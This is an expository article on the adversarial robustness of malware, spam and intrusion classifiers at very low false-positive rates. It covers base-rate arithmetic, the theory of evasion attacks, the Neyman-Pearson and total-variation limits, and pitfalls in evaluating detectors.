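# Adversarial robustness of security classifiers at low false-positive rates

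## Why security operators need very few false alarms

A security classifier is a program that sorts inputs into malicious and benign. Antivirus products classify files, spam filters classify email, intrusion detection systems classify network activity, and misuse filters classify the requests that people send to language models. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep catching malicious inputs after an attacker has altered them to look harmless. Researchers have proposed many ways to improve it, but most also make the classifier flag more benign inputs. Operators can tolerate very few of these false alarms. Malicious inputs are rare, so even a small error rate on the benign majority can produce far more false alarms than there are attacks.

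### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A typical classifier computes a score for each input, and a higher score means the input looks more malicious. The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every input that scores at or above it. In this field, "positive" means "flagged as malicious".

The classifier produces a false positive, or false alarm, when it flags a benign input, and a false negative, or missed attack, when it passes a malicious one. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags. The detection rate, which many papers call the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of malicious inputs that it flags. Neither rate depends on how common attacks are, so a classifier can have a 1% FPR on a network with a thousand attacks a day or on one with none.

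Raising the threshold lowers both the FPR and the detection rate. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate (vertical axis) against the FPR (horizontal axis) at every threshold. The detector flags nothing at the bottom left corner and everything at the top right. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal between those corners. A good detector's curve climbs steeply from the bottom left because the detector catches most attacks before it flags many benign inputs.

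Security operators work at the far left end of this curve. If an operator can accept an FPR of at most 0.1%, only the first thousandth of the chart's width is usable, which is too narrow to see on an ordinary plot. The area under the whole curve, a common summary statistic, is a poor guide to performance there or at any other single threshold. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) compared MalwareFormer, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a file, with an earlier network called AvastNet. AvastNet had a slightly larger area (99.68% against 99.61%), but at the thresholds in the comparison it raised 67 more false alarms and missed 46 more malicious files.

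### The base-rate arithmetic

Suppose a detector checks one million events a day and catches all 100 that are malicious. The number of daily false alarms is then the FPR times the 999,900 benign events.

| FPR | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 100 | about 1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 100 | about 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 100 | about 50% |
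| 0.001% | about 10 | 100 | about 91% |

Even a 1% FPR gives the analyst about 100 false alarms for every real one. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the alarms in the top row of the table take about 840 hours a day, which is full-time work for 105 people on eight-hour shifts. Those in the 0.01% row take about 17 hours a day.

The general formula is Bayes' theorem. Write b for the base rate (the malicious share of all events), D for the detection rate and F for the FPR. Then

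share of alarms that are real = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

In the example, b is 0.0001, so 1 − b is almost exactly 1. Even with a perfect detection rate, F therefore has to fall to about the size of b before half the alarms are real. Changes in D matter much less. If the detector caught only 70 of the 100 attacks at a 0.01% FPR, the share of real alarms would fall from 50% to 41%. If it caught all 100 but the FPR were ten times higher, the share would fall to 9%.

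Stefan Axelsson brought this argument to computer security in a 1999 conference paper, which became a journal article the next year, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined an installation with a few dozen users, one security officer and 100,000 loggable events a day, two of them intrusions. At an FPR of 1 in 100,000, the officer sees one false alarm a day and two real ones, so two thirds of the alarms are real. At 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of the alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that a useful detector needed an FPR below 1 in 100,000, and that these systems were limited more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognise intrusions. He found that several detectors in published tests had FPRs ten to a thousand times too high.

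He acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions. He had no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, so he relied on research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He expected the base rate of intrusions to fall over time, because faster computers would log more events while intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

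Detectors that do well in tests but would raise too many false alarms in deployment are still easy to find. *Bytes to Threats* reports 98.35% accuracy for MalwareFormer, with 253 false alarms on 13,022 benign files, an FPR of 1.94%. Malware made up 57% of the test files, so 98.5% of the alarms were real. On the million events above, the same detector at the same threshold would raise about 19,400 false alarms a day alongside 99 real ones, so only about 0.5% of its alarms would be real. An operator could raise the threshold, but how many detections that would lose depends on the left end of the ROC curve.

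The number of false alarms depends on how many items a classifier scans as well as on its false-positive rate (FPR). The malicious software package detector in *One Detector Fits All* (2025) produced about two false alarms a day for a public registry at a 0.1% FPR, and about one a day for a single company at a 10% FPR.

### What operators tolerate and what false alarms cost

Most large organisations send their alerts to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that decides which ones deserve a response. SOCs rarely publish their data, but *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analyses network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the SOC that guards the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre, which had a team of nine, received 115 million alerts, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. From 2020 it handled some of these automatically,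 for instance by blocking the address involved. Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack.

That figure is a share of alerts, so it doesn't directly measure the FPR, which also depends on how many benign events raised no alert. The remaining alerts were not all detector mistakes. At least 27% of the alerts came from real attacks that failed, and 49% were what SOC staff call benign triggers, where the rule fired correctly but on something with a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated version of Java that the organisation keeps for an old system.

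The distinction helps explain a disagreement in the research. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 SOC practitioners, who confirmed that their tools had high false-positive rates and that people had to check the alarms by hand. But the 18 SOC members interviewed by Kokulu and colleagues (2019) complained about the volume of alerts and were not especially worried about false positives. A possible reason is that practitioners attributed most of their so-called false positives to benign triggers, according to Yang and colleagues' account of follow-up interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes a similar disagreement over whether SOCs have more trouble with threats they have no rules for or with rules that are not specific enough.

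The label makes little difference to the person on shift, since a benign trigger takes time to dismiss too. It matters more to anyone who trains or tests a classifier on SOC records, because benign triggers and failed attacks can be grouped together as "alerts that came to nothing". The Illinois centre also had attacks that its network alerts could not detect, which accounted for four of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

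In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) list ways people cope with a steady stream of false alarms, including blanket suppression rules, skimming by severity and trusting tools' severity scores too much. All of these leave blind spots that a capable attacker can use. They can also remain after the original false alarms stop. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exclusions written to silence false alarms accumulate and persist in shared collections of detection rules. False alarms therefore eventually lead to missed detections as well as wasted time. In the data breach at the retailer Target, tools raised alerts before the attack, and the security operations center missed them.

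Antivirus software acts on alarms without an analyst reviewing them first, so tolerance for false alarms is even lower. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) ran 20 consumer products against 10,000 malware samples and a separate set of clean files in March 2026. Every product stopped more than 99% of the malware, but false alarms ranged from two for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda. F-Secure and TotalAV had the best protection, with two misses each, but lost the top award because each raised 19 false alarms. Kaspersky missed three samples and kept the top award. Eight products dropped to a lower award because of false alarms. The testers do not give the size of the clean set, so these counts cannot be converted into FPRs, but the awards show that the testers gave false alarms more weight than small differences in detection.

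In *Details of False Alarms* (2026), AV-Comparatives says that a security product should raise no false alarms, though as a concession its testers allow up to ten before they deduct anything. Vendors often object that the misclassified file was too new, too old or too rare to matter. AV-Comparatives mostly rejects this, because a detection rule that misfires on an obscure program may later misfire on a popular one. A single false alarm reported by a customer can create a lot of engineering and support work, and can sometimes cause data loss or stop a system from running.

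Some false alarms do affect widely used services. From 5 to 12 February 2026, Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, quarantined legitimate messages as phishing. Microsoft's notice on the incident, *EX1227432* (2026), attributes the error to an updated rule about web links that was meant to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reports that in May 2025 a machine-learning model in the same service marked messages from Gmail as spam. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* reports that on 2 September 2026 Microsoft's link scanner blocked ordinary Google search links in emails and Teams messages for about seven and a half hours.

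In these cases, unlike with an alert in a SOC queue, the system acted on its own verdict. Some evaluations now count false alarms that would trigger automatic action separately from those that only raise an alert. *SkillGate* (2026), which tests detectors of malicious skill files (add-on instructions for AI coding agents), reports both an ordinary FPR and a "block-grade" FPR, the share of benign files that a tool rates severely enough for an automatic policy to block them. On 1,500 benign files, SkillGate raised 17 false alarms on average, an FPR of 1.13%, while two tools that rely on static scanning reached 17.4% and 50.4%. A third competitor raised only 11 false alarms, mainly because it seldom flagged any files, including malicious ones. An FPR is therefore meaningful only alongside the detection rate at the same threshold.

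### Three families of model

A classifier usually scores an input using numbers called features, such as the size of a file, or a 1 or 0 for whether the word "invoice" occurs in an email. Published defences concern three main kinds of model that turn features into a score.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Training chooses the weights so that the boundary between malicious and benign examples has as wide a margin as possible on both sides. Other SVMs use a function called a kernel to draw curved boundaries.

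A decision tree applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests to individual features, such as whether a file exceeds a certain size, until it reaches a leaf that holds the score. Single trees tend to be inaccurate, so engineers combine many into an ensemble. A random forest averages the scores of trees trained on different random samples of the data. A boosted ensemble adds trees one after another, each fitted to correct the remaining errors.

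A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts all the weights together, in small steps that reduce the error on the training examples. Given enough data, a network can learn useful features by itself from raw bytes or text.

### Evasion attacks

All three kinds of model learn from past examples, and the usual way of testing them assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones. An attacker has every reason to break that assumption. In an evasion attack, someone changes a malicious input so that a trained detector passes it as benign while the input keeps its harmful function. The detector itself stays as it was. (Attackers can also tamper with the training data, which is a different problem with its own literature.)

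How well a detector holds up depends on the attacker one assumes. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) proposed that designers write down the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability before testing anything. The goal might be to get as much spam as possible past a filter. Knowledge can cover the training data, the features, the model type, its exact weights and threshold, and any feedback the attacker gets by submitting inputs and seeing the verdicts. Researchers call an attack "white-box" when the attacker knows the model completely and "black-box" when the attacker can only submit inputs and observe results. Most real attackers fall between the two.

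Biggio and colleagues advise designers to assume that very little will stay secret. Axelsson had made much the same point about commercial intrusion detectors, whose signatures anyone can study once the product is on sale. Testing against a fully informed attacker is also practical because, if the best possible attack within some limit fails, an attacker with less knowledge and the same limit will fail too. But such a test may make a detector look weaker than it would be in use.

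The limit in question is the attack budget. With no limit at all an attacker could replace a spam message with a birthday greeting, which would certainly pass the filter and would also no longer be spam. A budget caps the changes, for example at a number of features, bytes or inserted parts. Biggio and colleagues worked this out for a spam filter whose features record the presence (1) or absence (0) of particular words. The filter computes

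g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + w₀

and treats a message as legitimate when g(x) is below zero. The attacker looks for an altered message x′ that makes g(x′) as small as possible while differing from x in at most n_max words. By repeating the test with larger and larger values of n_max, a designer can see whether detection declines gradually or collapses after a few changed words. A result for one budget carries no promise about a larger one.

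In this example, each feature stands for one word that a sender can add or disguise, so the researchers could alter the lists of ones and zeros directly without changing the emails. They were working in feature space, meaning on the numbers that the detector computes. Attackers have to work in problem space, where they must produce a message that people can read or a file that runs.

For programs, changing the features a detector sees can be very different from changing the file itself. Many malware detectors use features that summarise an entire file, and much research starts from these summaries. For example, *EMBER2024* (2025), a public benchmark, supplies feature vectors and labels for more than 3.2 million malicious and benign files in six formats. Changing one number in a vector is easy, but building a working program that has the new vector may be impossible, because features depend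 on one another and the program must still do its job. An attack in feature space can therefore overstate what attackers can do. It can also understate it if the attack is limited to changing two or three features, because a single edit to a file may change dozens.

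## How a strict threshold magnifies the effect of an attack

An evasion attack lowers the score that a detector gives to a malicious input. The number of detections lost depends on the threshold. If the threshold is lenient, most malicious inputs score far above it and are still detected after losing a few points. A very low FPR requires a threshold close to the malicious inputs' scores, so the same loss of points pushes many more of them below it.

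### A model with two bell curves

In the simplest model of this effect, benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and malicious scores follow a normal distribution with mean d and the same variance. An attack lowers every malicious score by e and does not change benign scores.

Write a for the FPR that the operator accepts, and z for the score that only a share a of benign inputs exceed. The threshold has to be at z, which is 3.09 for an FPR of 0.1%. Write Φ(t) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. Altered malicious inputs have a mean score of d − e, so

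detection rate under attack = Φ(d − e − z)

Without an attack, e is zero. The table uses d = 5 and e = 2.

| FPR | Threshold z | Detection, no attack | Detection under attack | FPR if the operator lowers the threshold to restore detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 99.6% | 75% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 97% | 46% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 90% | 24% | 4% |

The attack success rate is the share of previously detected malicious inputs that evade detection after an attack. Here, the same attack has a success rate of 25% at a 1% FPR, 52% at 0.1% and 74% at 0.01%.

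The operator can offset the attack by lowering the threshold by e, but this causes many more false alarms. At a 0.1% FPR the threshold would fall from 3.09 to 1.09, and about 14% of benign inputs score above 1.09. With a million events a day, as in the base-rate example, false alarms would rise from about 1,000 to about 138,000. The multiple is larger when the original threshold is stricter, because a bell curve thins out proportionally faster further from its centre. False alarms grow 37-fold from an original FPR of 1%, 138-fold from 0.1% and about 430-fold from 0.01%.

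The loss in percentage points is greatest when the threshold is halfway between the average malicious scores before and after the attack. Here that is a threshold of 4, which gives an FPR of about 0.003%, and the attack cuts detection from 84% to 16%. At stricter thresholds, the loss shrinks because the detector already misses many unaltered inputs, but the attack success rate keeps rising.

### What the model leaves out

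Normal curves approximate some detectors' scores reasonably well. *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2022) proves that if a detector adds up evidence from very many weak, independent features, the scores of both classes approach normal curves with equal spread. However, security features are rarely independent, and the approximation is usually worst in the far tail, where strict thresholds lie.

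Misjudging the tail of the noise distribution can greatly increase false alarms. *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (2019) describes a simulated detector with a threshold chosen to give 5% false alarms under normally distributed noise. When extreme values were more common than a normal curve predicts, the same threshold produced 29.81% false alarms. A more cautious threshold kept false alarms to 0.83% but let stealthy attackers do more damage.

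Another simplification in the model is that the attack lowers every malicious score by the same amount. In practice, some malicious inputs are easier to disguise than others, and an attacker who can query the detector may stop modifying an input as soon as it passes.

The most important omission is that training can change both d and e. At a fixed FPR, detection of unaltered malicious inputs depends on d, and detection of altered ones depends on d − e. Suppose a defence lowers e from 2 to 1 and d from 5 to 4.5. At a 0.1% FPR, detection under attack rises from 46% to 66%, while detection of unaltered malicious inputs falls from 97% to 92%. If the defence had lowered d and e by equal amounts, it would have detected fewer unaltered malicious inputs and no more altered ones.

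### How a linear detector trades d against e

In a linear detector the trade-off is visible in the weights. Suppose the features are independent and have variance 1 in both classes, and that feature i is on average mᵢ higher in malicious inputs. The attacker can shift every feature by up to r. Dividing the score by its standard deviation puts it on the scale of the model above:

d = (w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ) / √(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

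e = r(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) / √(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

A weight on a weak feature adds little to d, but it adds as much to e as the same weight on a strong feature. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) derives the best linear compromise for this kind of attacker. In the notation used here, each feature's weight is its mᵢ moved towards zero by r, and features with an mᵢ within r of zero get no weight. The paper assumes that the attacker alters inputs from both classes, but the same calculation works if only malicious inputs change.

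For example, a classifier might have one strong feature with m = 4 and nine weak ones with m = 1, with r = 1. Without an attacker, the best weights are proportional to m, which gives d = 5 and e = 2.6. The robust weights keep only the strong feature, which gives d = 4 and e = 1.

| FPR | Ordinary weights, no attack | Ordinary weights, attacked | Robust weights, no attack | Robust weights, attacked |
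|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 53% | 95% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 25% | 82% | 46% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 9% | 61% | 24% |

The robust weights always detect more under attack, but at a strict threshold they lose more ordinary detection relative to that gain. At a 1% FPR, their detection rate is about four percentage points lower on unaltered inputs and 22 points higher under attack. At 0.01%, the loss is about twice the gain. The robust weights therefore catch more malicious inputs overall only if the share of attackers who alter their inputs is above about 16% at a 1% FPR, 41% at 0.1% or 67% at 0.01%.

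To keep the original 97% detection of unaltered inputs with the robust weights, an operator would have to accept a false-positive rate of about 1.8% instead of 0.1%.

The right weights also depend on the attack budget. If attackers can make large changes to only a few features, spreading the weights evenly is the remedy instead.

### A limit for every detector

Better weights or a better model can help only if malicious inputs still differ from benign ones after the attack. The standard measure of that difference is the total variation distance (TV). If P(A) is the share of benign inputs that fall in a set A, and Q(A) is the share of malicious inputs in A after the attack, then TV is the largest value of Q(A) − P(A) over all sets A.

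The limit follows in two steps. Let A be the set of inputs that a detector flags, so that P(A) is its FPR and Q(A) is its detection rate under attack. Their difference cannot exceed TV, because TV is the largest such difference for any set. Therefore

detection rate under attack ≤ FPR + TV

The inequality comes from the theory of hypothesis testing. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) applies it to detectors of machine-written text. The inequality means that no detector's ROC curve can rise more than TV above the diagonal, as *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) explains.

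If the attacker imitates benign inputs perfectly, TV is zero and the detection rate cannot exceed the FPR. A detector with a 0.1% FPR then catches at most 0.1% of attacks, which is no better than flagging one input in a thousand at random. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because false alarms rise in proportion to detections. Malware whose features all fit inside benign programs comes close to this case. *Can we spot a fake?* (2024) proves that near-perfect imitation is sometimes possible with limited changes, so that for any test the FPR and the share of missed fakes add up to almost 100% or more. However, the forger in that proof starts from genuine data, while a malware author starts from a program that has to do harm.

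At low FPRs the total variation bound is often far too loose. In the bell-curve model with d = 5 and e = 2, TV is about 0.87, so at a 0.1% FPR the bound allows up to 87% detection, but the best possible detector reaches only 46%. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, that detector ranks inputs by how much more common they are among malicious inputs than among benign ones, and flags from the top of the list until it reaches the permitted FPR. Training a classifier for this goal is called Neyman–Pearson classification, which *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) defines as keeping the error on one class below a set limit while minimising the error on the other.

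The same ranking gives a sharper bound for strict thresholds. If no kind of input is more than K times as common among altered malicious inputs as among benign ones, then any set containing a fraction a of the benign inputs contains at most a fraction K × a of the malicious ones. Suppose attackers make all their malware indistinguishable from one unusual type of benign file, which accounts for 1% of benign files, so that K is 100. A detector can catch all the malware by flagging every file of that type, at an FPR of 1%. At an FPR of 0.1%, it can flag only a tenth of those files, so it catches only 10% of the malware. Yet TV is 0.99, so by that measure the two classes are almost completely different. Attackers facing a strict threshold can therefore imitate a rare kind of benign input instead of a typical one, provided it is common enough that flagging all of it would exceed the operator's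 FPR limit.

Both bounds apply to decisions about one input at a time. A detector that can group inputs by source has more evidence for each decision. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if the distributions of single samples are a total variation distance of δ apart, the distributions of n independent samples are at least 1 − 2exp(−nδ²/2) apart. With δ = 0.1 and 1,000 independent messages from one sender, this lower bound is about 0.99. If the imitation is perfect, δ is zero and grouping doesn't help.

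### Loss that better training can avoid

A detector that fails under attack has not necessarily reached any of these limits. It may simply rely on features that are easy to change. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, separate the two causes with an identity. Write L for a classifier's error rate when an attacker changes each input in the worst possible way, L* for the lowest such rate that any classifier can reach, and L₀ for the lowest error rate possible without an attacker. Then

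L − L₀ = (L − L*) + (L* − L₀)

Better training can reduce L − L*, but only a smaller attack budget or different features could reduce L* − L₀, the increase that comes from having that attacker at all.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) estimates L* for real data. It pairs examples from opposite classes that an attacker could turn into the same input. No classifier can get both members of such a pair right, so pairing as many examples as possible gives a minimum error rate for all classifiers. On three standard sets of small images, the paper compares this minimum with the error of neural networks trained to resist attacks. The gap widened as the attack budget grew, and it was largest on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs of objects and animals. Some of the gap may come from the method, since a finite sample contains fewer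 matching pairs than the full range of possible images would.

In the setting that Delgosha and colleagues study, the number of features an attacker can change determines whether a better detector can avoid the loss. Each input has n features, each carrying a little independent evidence about the class, and the attacker can change k of them by any amount. A detector that adds up all the evidence is easy to defeat, because one extreme value can outweigh everything else. Delgosha and colleagues instead discard the k highest and k lowest pieces of evidence and add up the rest. They prove that as n grows, this detector does as well as if there were no attacker, provided that k grows more slowly than the square root of n. If k grows faster than that, no classifier can do better than random guessing.

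The theorem assumes that the two classes are equally common and that every feature is equally informative. It is also a result about the limit as n tends to infinity, so the square root of a real detector's feature count is not a safe budget.

All three papers count total errors. A detector could come close to the lowest possible total and still be far from the best detection rate at a 0.1% FPR.

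### Robust classification when one class is rare

Dobriban and colleagues study classes of unequal size, which are nearly always present in security. In their main model, both classes are normally distributed with the same spread. Let each class's average lie a distance s from the midpoint between the two averages, and let a share b of the inputs be malicious. The attacker can move any input, benign or malicious, by a total distance of up to r in feature space. The defender's goal is to minimise the share of inputs that the attacker can get misclassified.

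Without an attacker, the best classifier measures how far each input lies from the midpoint in the malicious direction and flags the input if that distance exceeds ln((1 − b)/b) / 2s. Dobriban and colleagues prove that the best robust classifier is the same except that s − r replaces s. The attack effectively moves each class closer to the midpoint by r. Their proof uses the fact that, among all regions with the same probability under a normal distribution, one with a flat boundary gains the least probability when it expands by a fixed distance in every direction. The attacker can therefore push the fewest inputs across a flat boundary, and no neural network can improve on it in this model.

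If the classes are equal in size, ln((1 − b)/b) is zero and both thresholds are at the midpoint, so the same classifier is best with and without an attacker. If the sizes differ, the thresholds differ too, and no classifier can minimise both the error with an attacker and the error without one, even with more data or computing power.

Whether the threshold rises or falls matters for security. One of the paper's examples has s = 1, r = 0.5 and a rare class that makes up 20% of inputs. If the rare class is malicious, the threshold rises from 0.69 to 1.39 when the classifier becomes robust. The FPR on unaltered benign inputs falls from 4.5% to 0.9%, but so does detection of altered malicious inputs, from 42% to 19%. The classifier is more robust in the paper's sense because it classifies altered inputs from the common class more accurately, at the expense of the rare class.

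This objective does not match the usual security problem. Benign inputs stay where they are, because software companies do not normally alter their programs to look like malware. Operators also fix an FPR and try to catch as much as they can, rather than weighting every error equally as this objective does. Under those conditions, the conflict disappears for this attacker. The attacker can always move every malicious input a distance r towards the benign average, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no detector at that FPR can then catch more than Φ(2s − r − z) of them. The ordinary linear detector catches exactly that share, so it is the best choice with or without an attack.

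The conflict can return with a different attack budget. In the ten-feature example above, the attacker could shift each feature separately, and the ordinary and robust weights differed at every fixed FPR. The conflict also depends on the structure of the data. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Javanmard and Mehrabi that a single classifier can be nearly optimal for both goals when a few hidden factors determine the features. Real malware features are also far from normally distributed, since many are counts or yes-or-no values. Of the assumptions Dobriban and colleagues make, unequal class sizes fit security data best, but class sizes don't affect the threshold when the FPR is fixed.

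### A fixed false-positive rate and an attacker who knows the detector

*On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) studies a detector whose operator must keep its FPR at or below a tolerance δ. The operator knows exactly how common each kind of event is among benign users but has no examples of attacks. The attacker knows everything about the detector and chooses which events to produce.

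If the attacker can produce any event, the detector is almost useless. A detector with fixed rules has to let at least one kind of event through, since flagging everything would mean an FPR of 100%. If the attacker produces only that kind of event, the detector misses every attack. A detector that decides partly at random does slightly better. Its best strategy is to flag every event with the same probability δ, the tolerated FPR, so it misses a share 1 − δ of the attacks. When δ is 0.1%, it catches one attack in a thousand.

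El-Yaniv and Nisenson therefore study an attacker whose behaviour must differ from benign behaviour by at least some minimum. Their main measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

q₁ log(q₁/p₁) + … + q_N log(q_N/p_N)

where pᵢ is the share of benign events that are of kind i and qᵢ is the attacker's share. The order matters. With p and q exchanged, an attacker could make the divergence as large as required just by avoiding one event that benign users produce, and the requirement would have no effect.

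They prove that the attacker's best strategy uses at most two kinds of event, unless the detector's rules let the attacker do as well as an unrestricted one. When it uses two, one is rare among benign users and provides the required difference, while the other is common and less likely to raise an alarm. With so few strategies to check, a linear program, a routine type of optimisation, can find the best probability of flagging each kind of event.

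In numerical tests with 50 kinds of event and a tolerance of 5%, neither fixed nor random rules worked well when the required difference was small. At larger differences, random rules missed far fewer attacks than fixed ones, until the difference was large enough for fixed rules to work too. Even a substantial required difference may not help. In one example, benign users produced 16 kinds of event 5% of the time each and another kind 20% of the time. With a required divergence of 3, the program found no better rule than flagging everything with probability δ, the tolerance.

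The results also cast doubt on the common practice of designing anomaly detectors to flag whatever is rarest among benign users. El-Yaniv and Nisenson show that this is the best fixed rule only if the attacker has enough freedom to exploit the alternatives, including by using rare events. An intruder who has watched a legitimate user may instead stick to that user's most common actions.

The fixed tolerance fits security practice well, but how well the other assumptions fit depends on the application. An intruder who imitates someone's typing rhythm to get past a login check can produce almost any pattern, so the pessimistic result is relevant there. Malware has to carry out its harmful function, so it can't produce many of the events that a benign program could. Operators also usually have many past examples of malware, and they never know the benign distribution exactly. Random rules are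 weaker if the attacker can try repeatedly, because an input that the detector flags half the time will probably get through within a few attempts.

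## Measuring robustness at a fixed false-positive rate

Testers have to estimate the FPR at each threshold from a sample of benign inputs, although the calculations so far treated it as known. If the sample is too small, or if two detectors run at different FPRs, a comparison of their robustness can be wrong.

### What a fair test needs

Apart from the training data, a tester needs two separate sets of inputs. The first contains benign inputs and is used only to set thresholds. The tester adjusts each model's threshold until every model flags the same share of these inputs, then fixes the thresholds. The tester then uses the second set, which no model has seen, to measure each model's detection rate and actual FPR at its threshold.

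Many malware researchers don't use separate data to choose the threshold. They draw the ROC curve on the test data and read off the detection rate at the FPR they want. An operator can't do this, because they have to pick a threshold before the files arrive. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021) found in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* that this shortcut could change the reported detection rate by more than 30% in relative terms, and that the error generally grew as the FPR fell.

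Setting the threshold on a separate set doesn't guarantee the intended FPR either. Nguyen and colleagues aimed for nine tenths of each FPR limit to leave a margin. With a limit of 0.1%, an ensemble of boosted trees still had an FPR of 0.149% on the test files, while an ensemble of neural networks had 0.097%. A fair report therefore gives the FPR measured on the test files next to the detection rate.

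The tester then repeats the attack with growing budgets, as in the spam-filter example, but keeps the threshold fixed. A 2025 competition for Android malware detectors at the IEEE SaTML conference worked roughly this way. Detectors had to stay at or below a 1% FPR on 5,000 benign apps, and the organisers measured detection after an attacker had changed up to 25, 50 or 100 features. *DeepTrust* (2025) reports the results for the winning system, also called DeepTrust, and for two baselines built on support vector machines.

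| Detector | FPR | No attack | 25 features | 50 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78% | 43% | 34% | 20% |
| SecSVM | 0.44% | 75% | 15% | 11% | 5% |
| DREBIN | 0.36% | 77% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |

Without an attack, the three perform almost equally well, and DREBIN beats SecSVM. However, the rule set only a maximum number of false positives, so the entrants' FPRs differed. DeepTrust had 49 false positives, one below the limit, while SecSVM had only 22. A looser threshold would have helped SecSVM under attack, so part of DeepTrust's lead may come from its higher FPR.

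### Attack success rate and the common malware set

Many papers report the attack success rate. Its denominator, the malware detected before the attack, differs from model to model. Suppose detector A catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files and the attack hides 270 of them, a success rate of 30%. Detector B catches only 500, and the attack hides 50, a success rate of 10%. B looks three times as robust, yet it catches 450 files under attack and A catches 630. If the files that a detector already misses stay missed, the two measures are linked by

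detection rate under attack = detection rate without attack × (1 − attack success rate)

B may also have had an easier test, because a detector that catches little malware tends to catch the most blatant samples, which are harder to disguise.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studies detectors that adapt to new malware every month. It avoids this second problem by setting every model's threshold on the same held-out benign files and attacking only the malware that all the models detect at the fixed FPR. In the example above, A and B might both detect the same 480 files before the attack, and after it A might miss 60 of them and B 45. The attack's success rates would then be 12.5% against A and 9.4% against B, and most of B's apparent advantage would disappear.

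The correction introduces its own bias. The weakest model largely determines which files are in the set, so the set contains only the most confidently detected malware. The success rates therefore probably understate how often an attacker could succeed with malware in general. Adding one poor detector to the comparison can also change the figures for all the others.

The set also shrinks quickly as the FPR falls. In the September 2024 data, which had 1,337 malware files, the nine models that Li and colleagues compared had 317 detected files in common at a 2% FPR, 188 at 1% and 54 at 0.5%. With 54 files, one evasion changes the success rate by almost two percentage points. The results at 0.5% and 2% also come from different files, so the difference between them is not due to the threshold alone. A test that reports the success rate on the common set should therefore also report detection under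 attack on all the malware, which is closer to what an operator would experience.

### Accuracy, F1 and the area under the curve

Like the area under the ROC curve, accuracy and F1 can look excellent for a detector that is useless at a low FPR. Take 10,000 malicious and 10,000 benign files. Detector C gives 100 of the benign files higher scores than any malware, and ranks everything else perfectly. Detector D gives 9,000 of the malicious files higher scores than any benign file, but can't tell the other 1,000 from benign ones. The table includes F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real:

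F1 = 2 × true alarms / (2 × true alarms + false alarms + missed attacks)

| | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.995 | 0.947 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Detection at 1% FPR | 100% | 90% |
| Detection at 0.1% FPR | 0% | 90% |

For accuracy and F1, C's threshold is just below the lowest-scoring malware, and D's is just above the highest-scoring benign file. C does better than D on every measure except the last. At a 0.1% FPR, C can flag at most ten benign files, and it reaches that limit before flagging any malware.

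Real detectors fail this way too. Nguyen and colleagues compared several models on EMBER2018, a public dataset of Windows files. A form of logistic regression had the highest accuracy, 94.7%, and an area under the ROC curve of 98.2%, but the area under the part of its curve below a 0.1% FPR was zero.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, on benign programs built with software tools missing from its training data. The area under the curve was 0.958, but at FPRs of 1% or below the network detected no malware, because it gave 18% of these benign programs scores above 0.999. Boosted trees using features of the file's structure still caught 99.2% of the malware.

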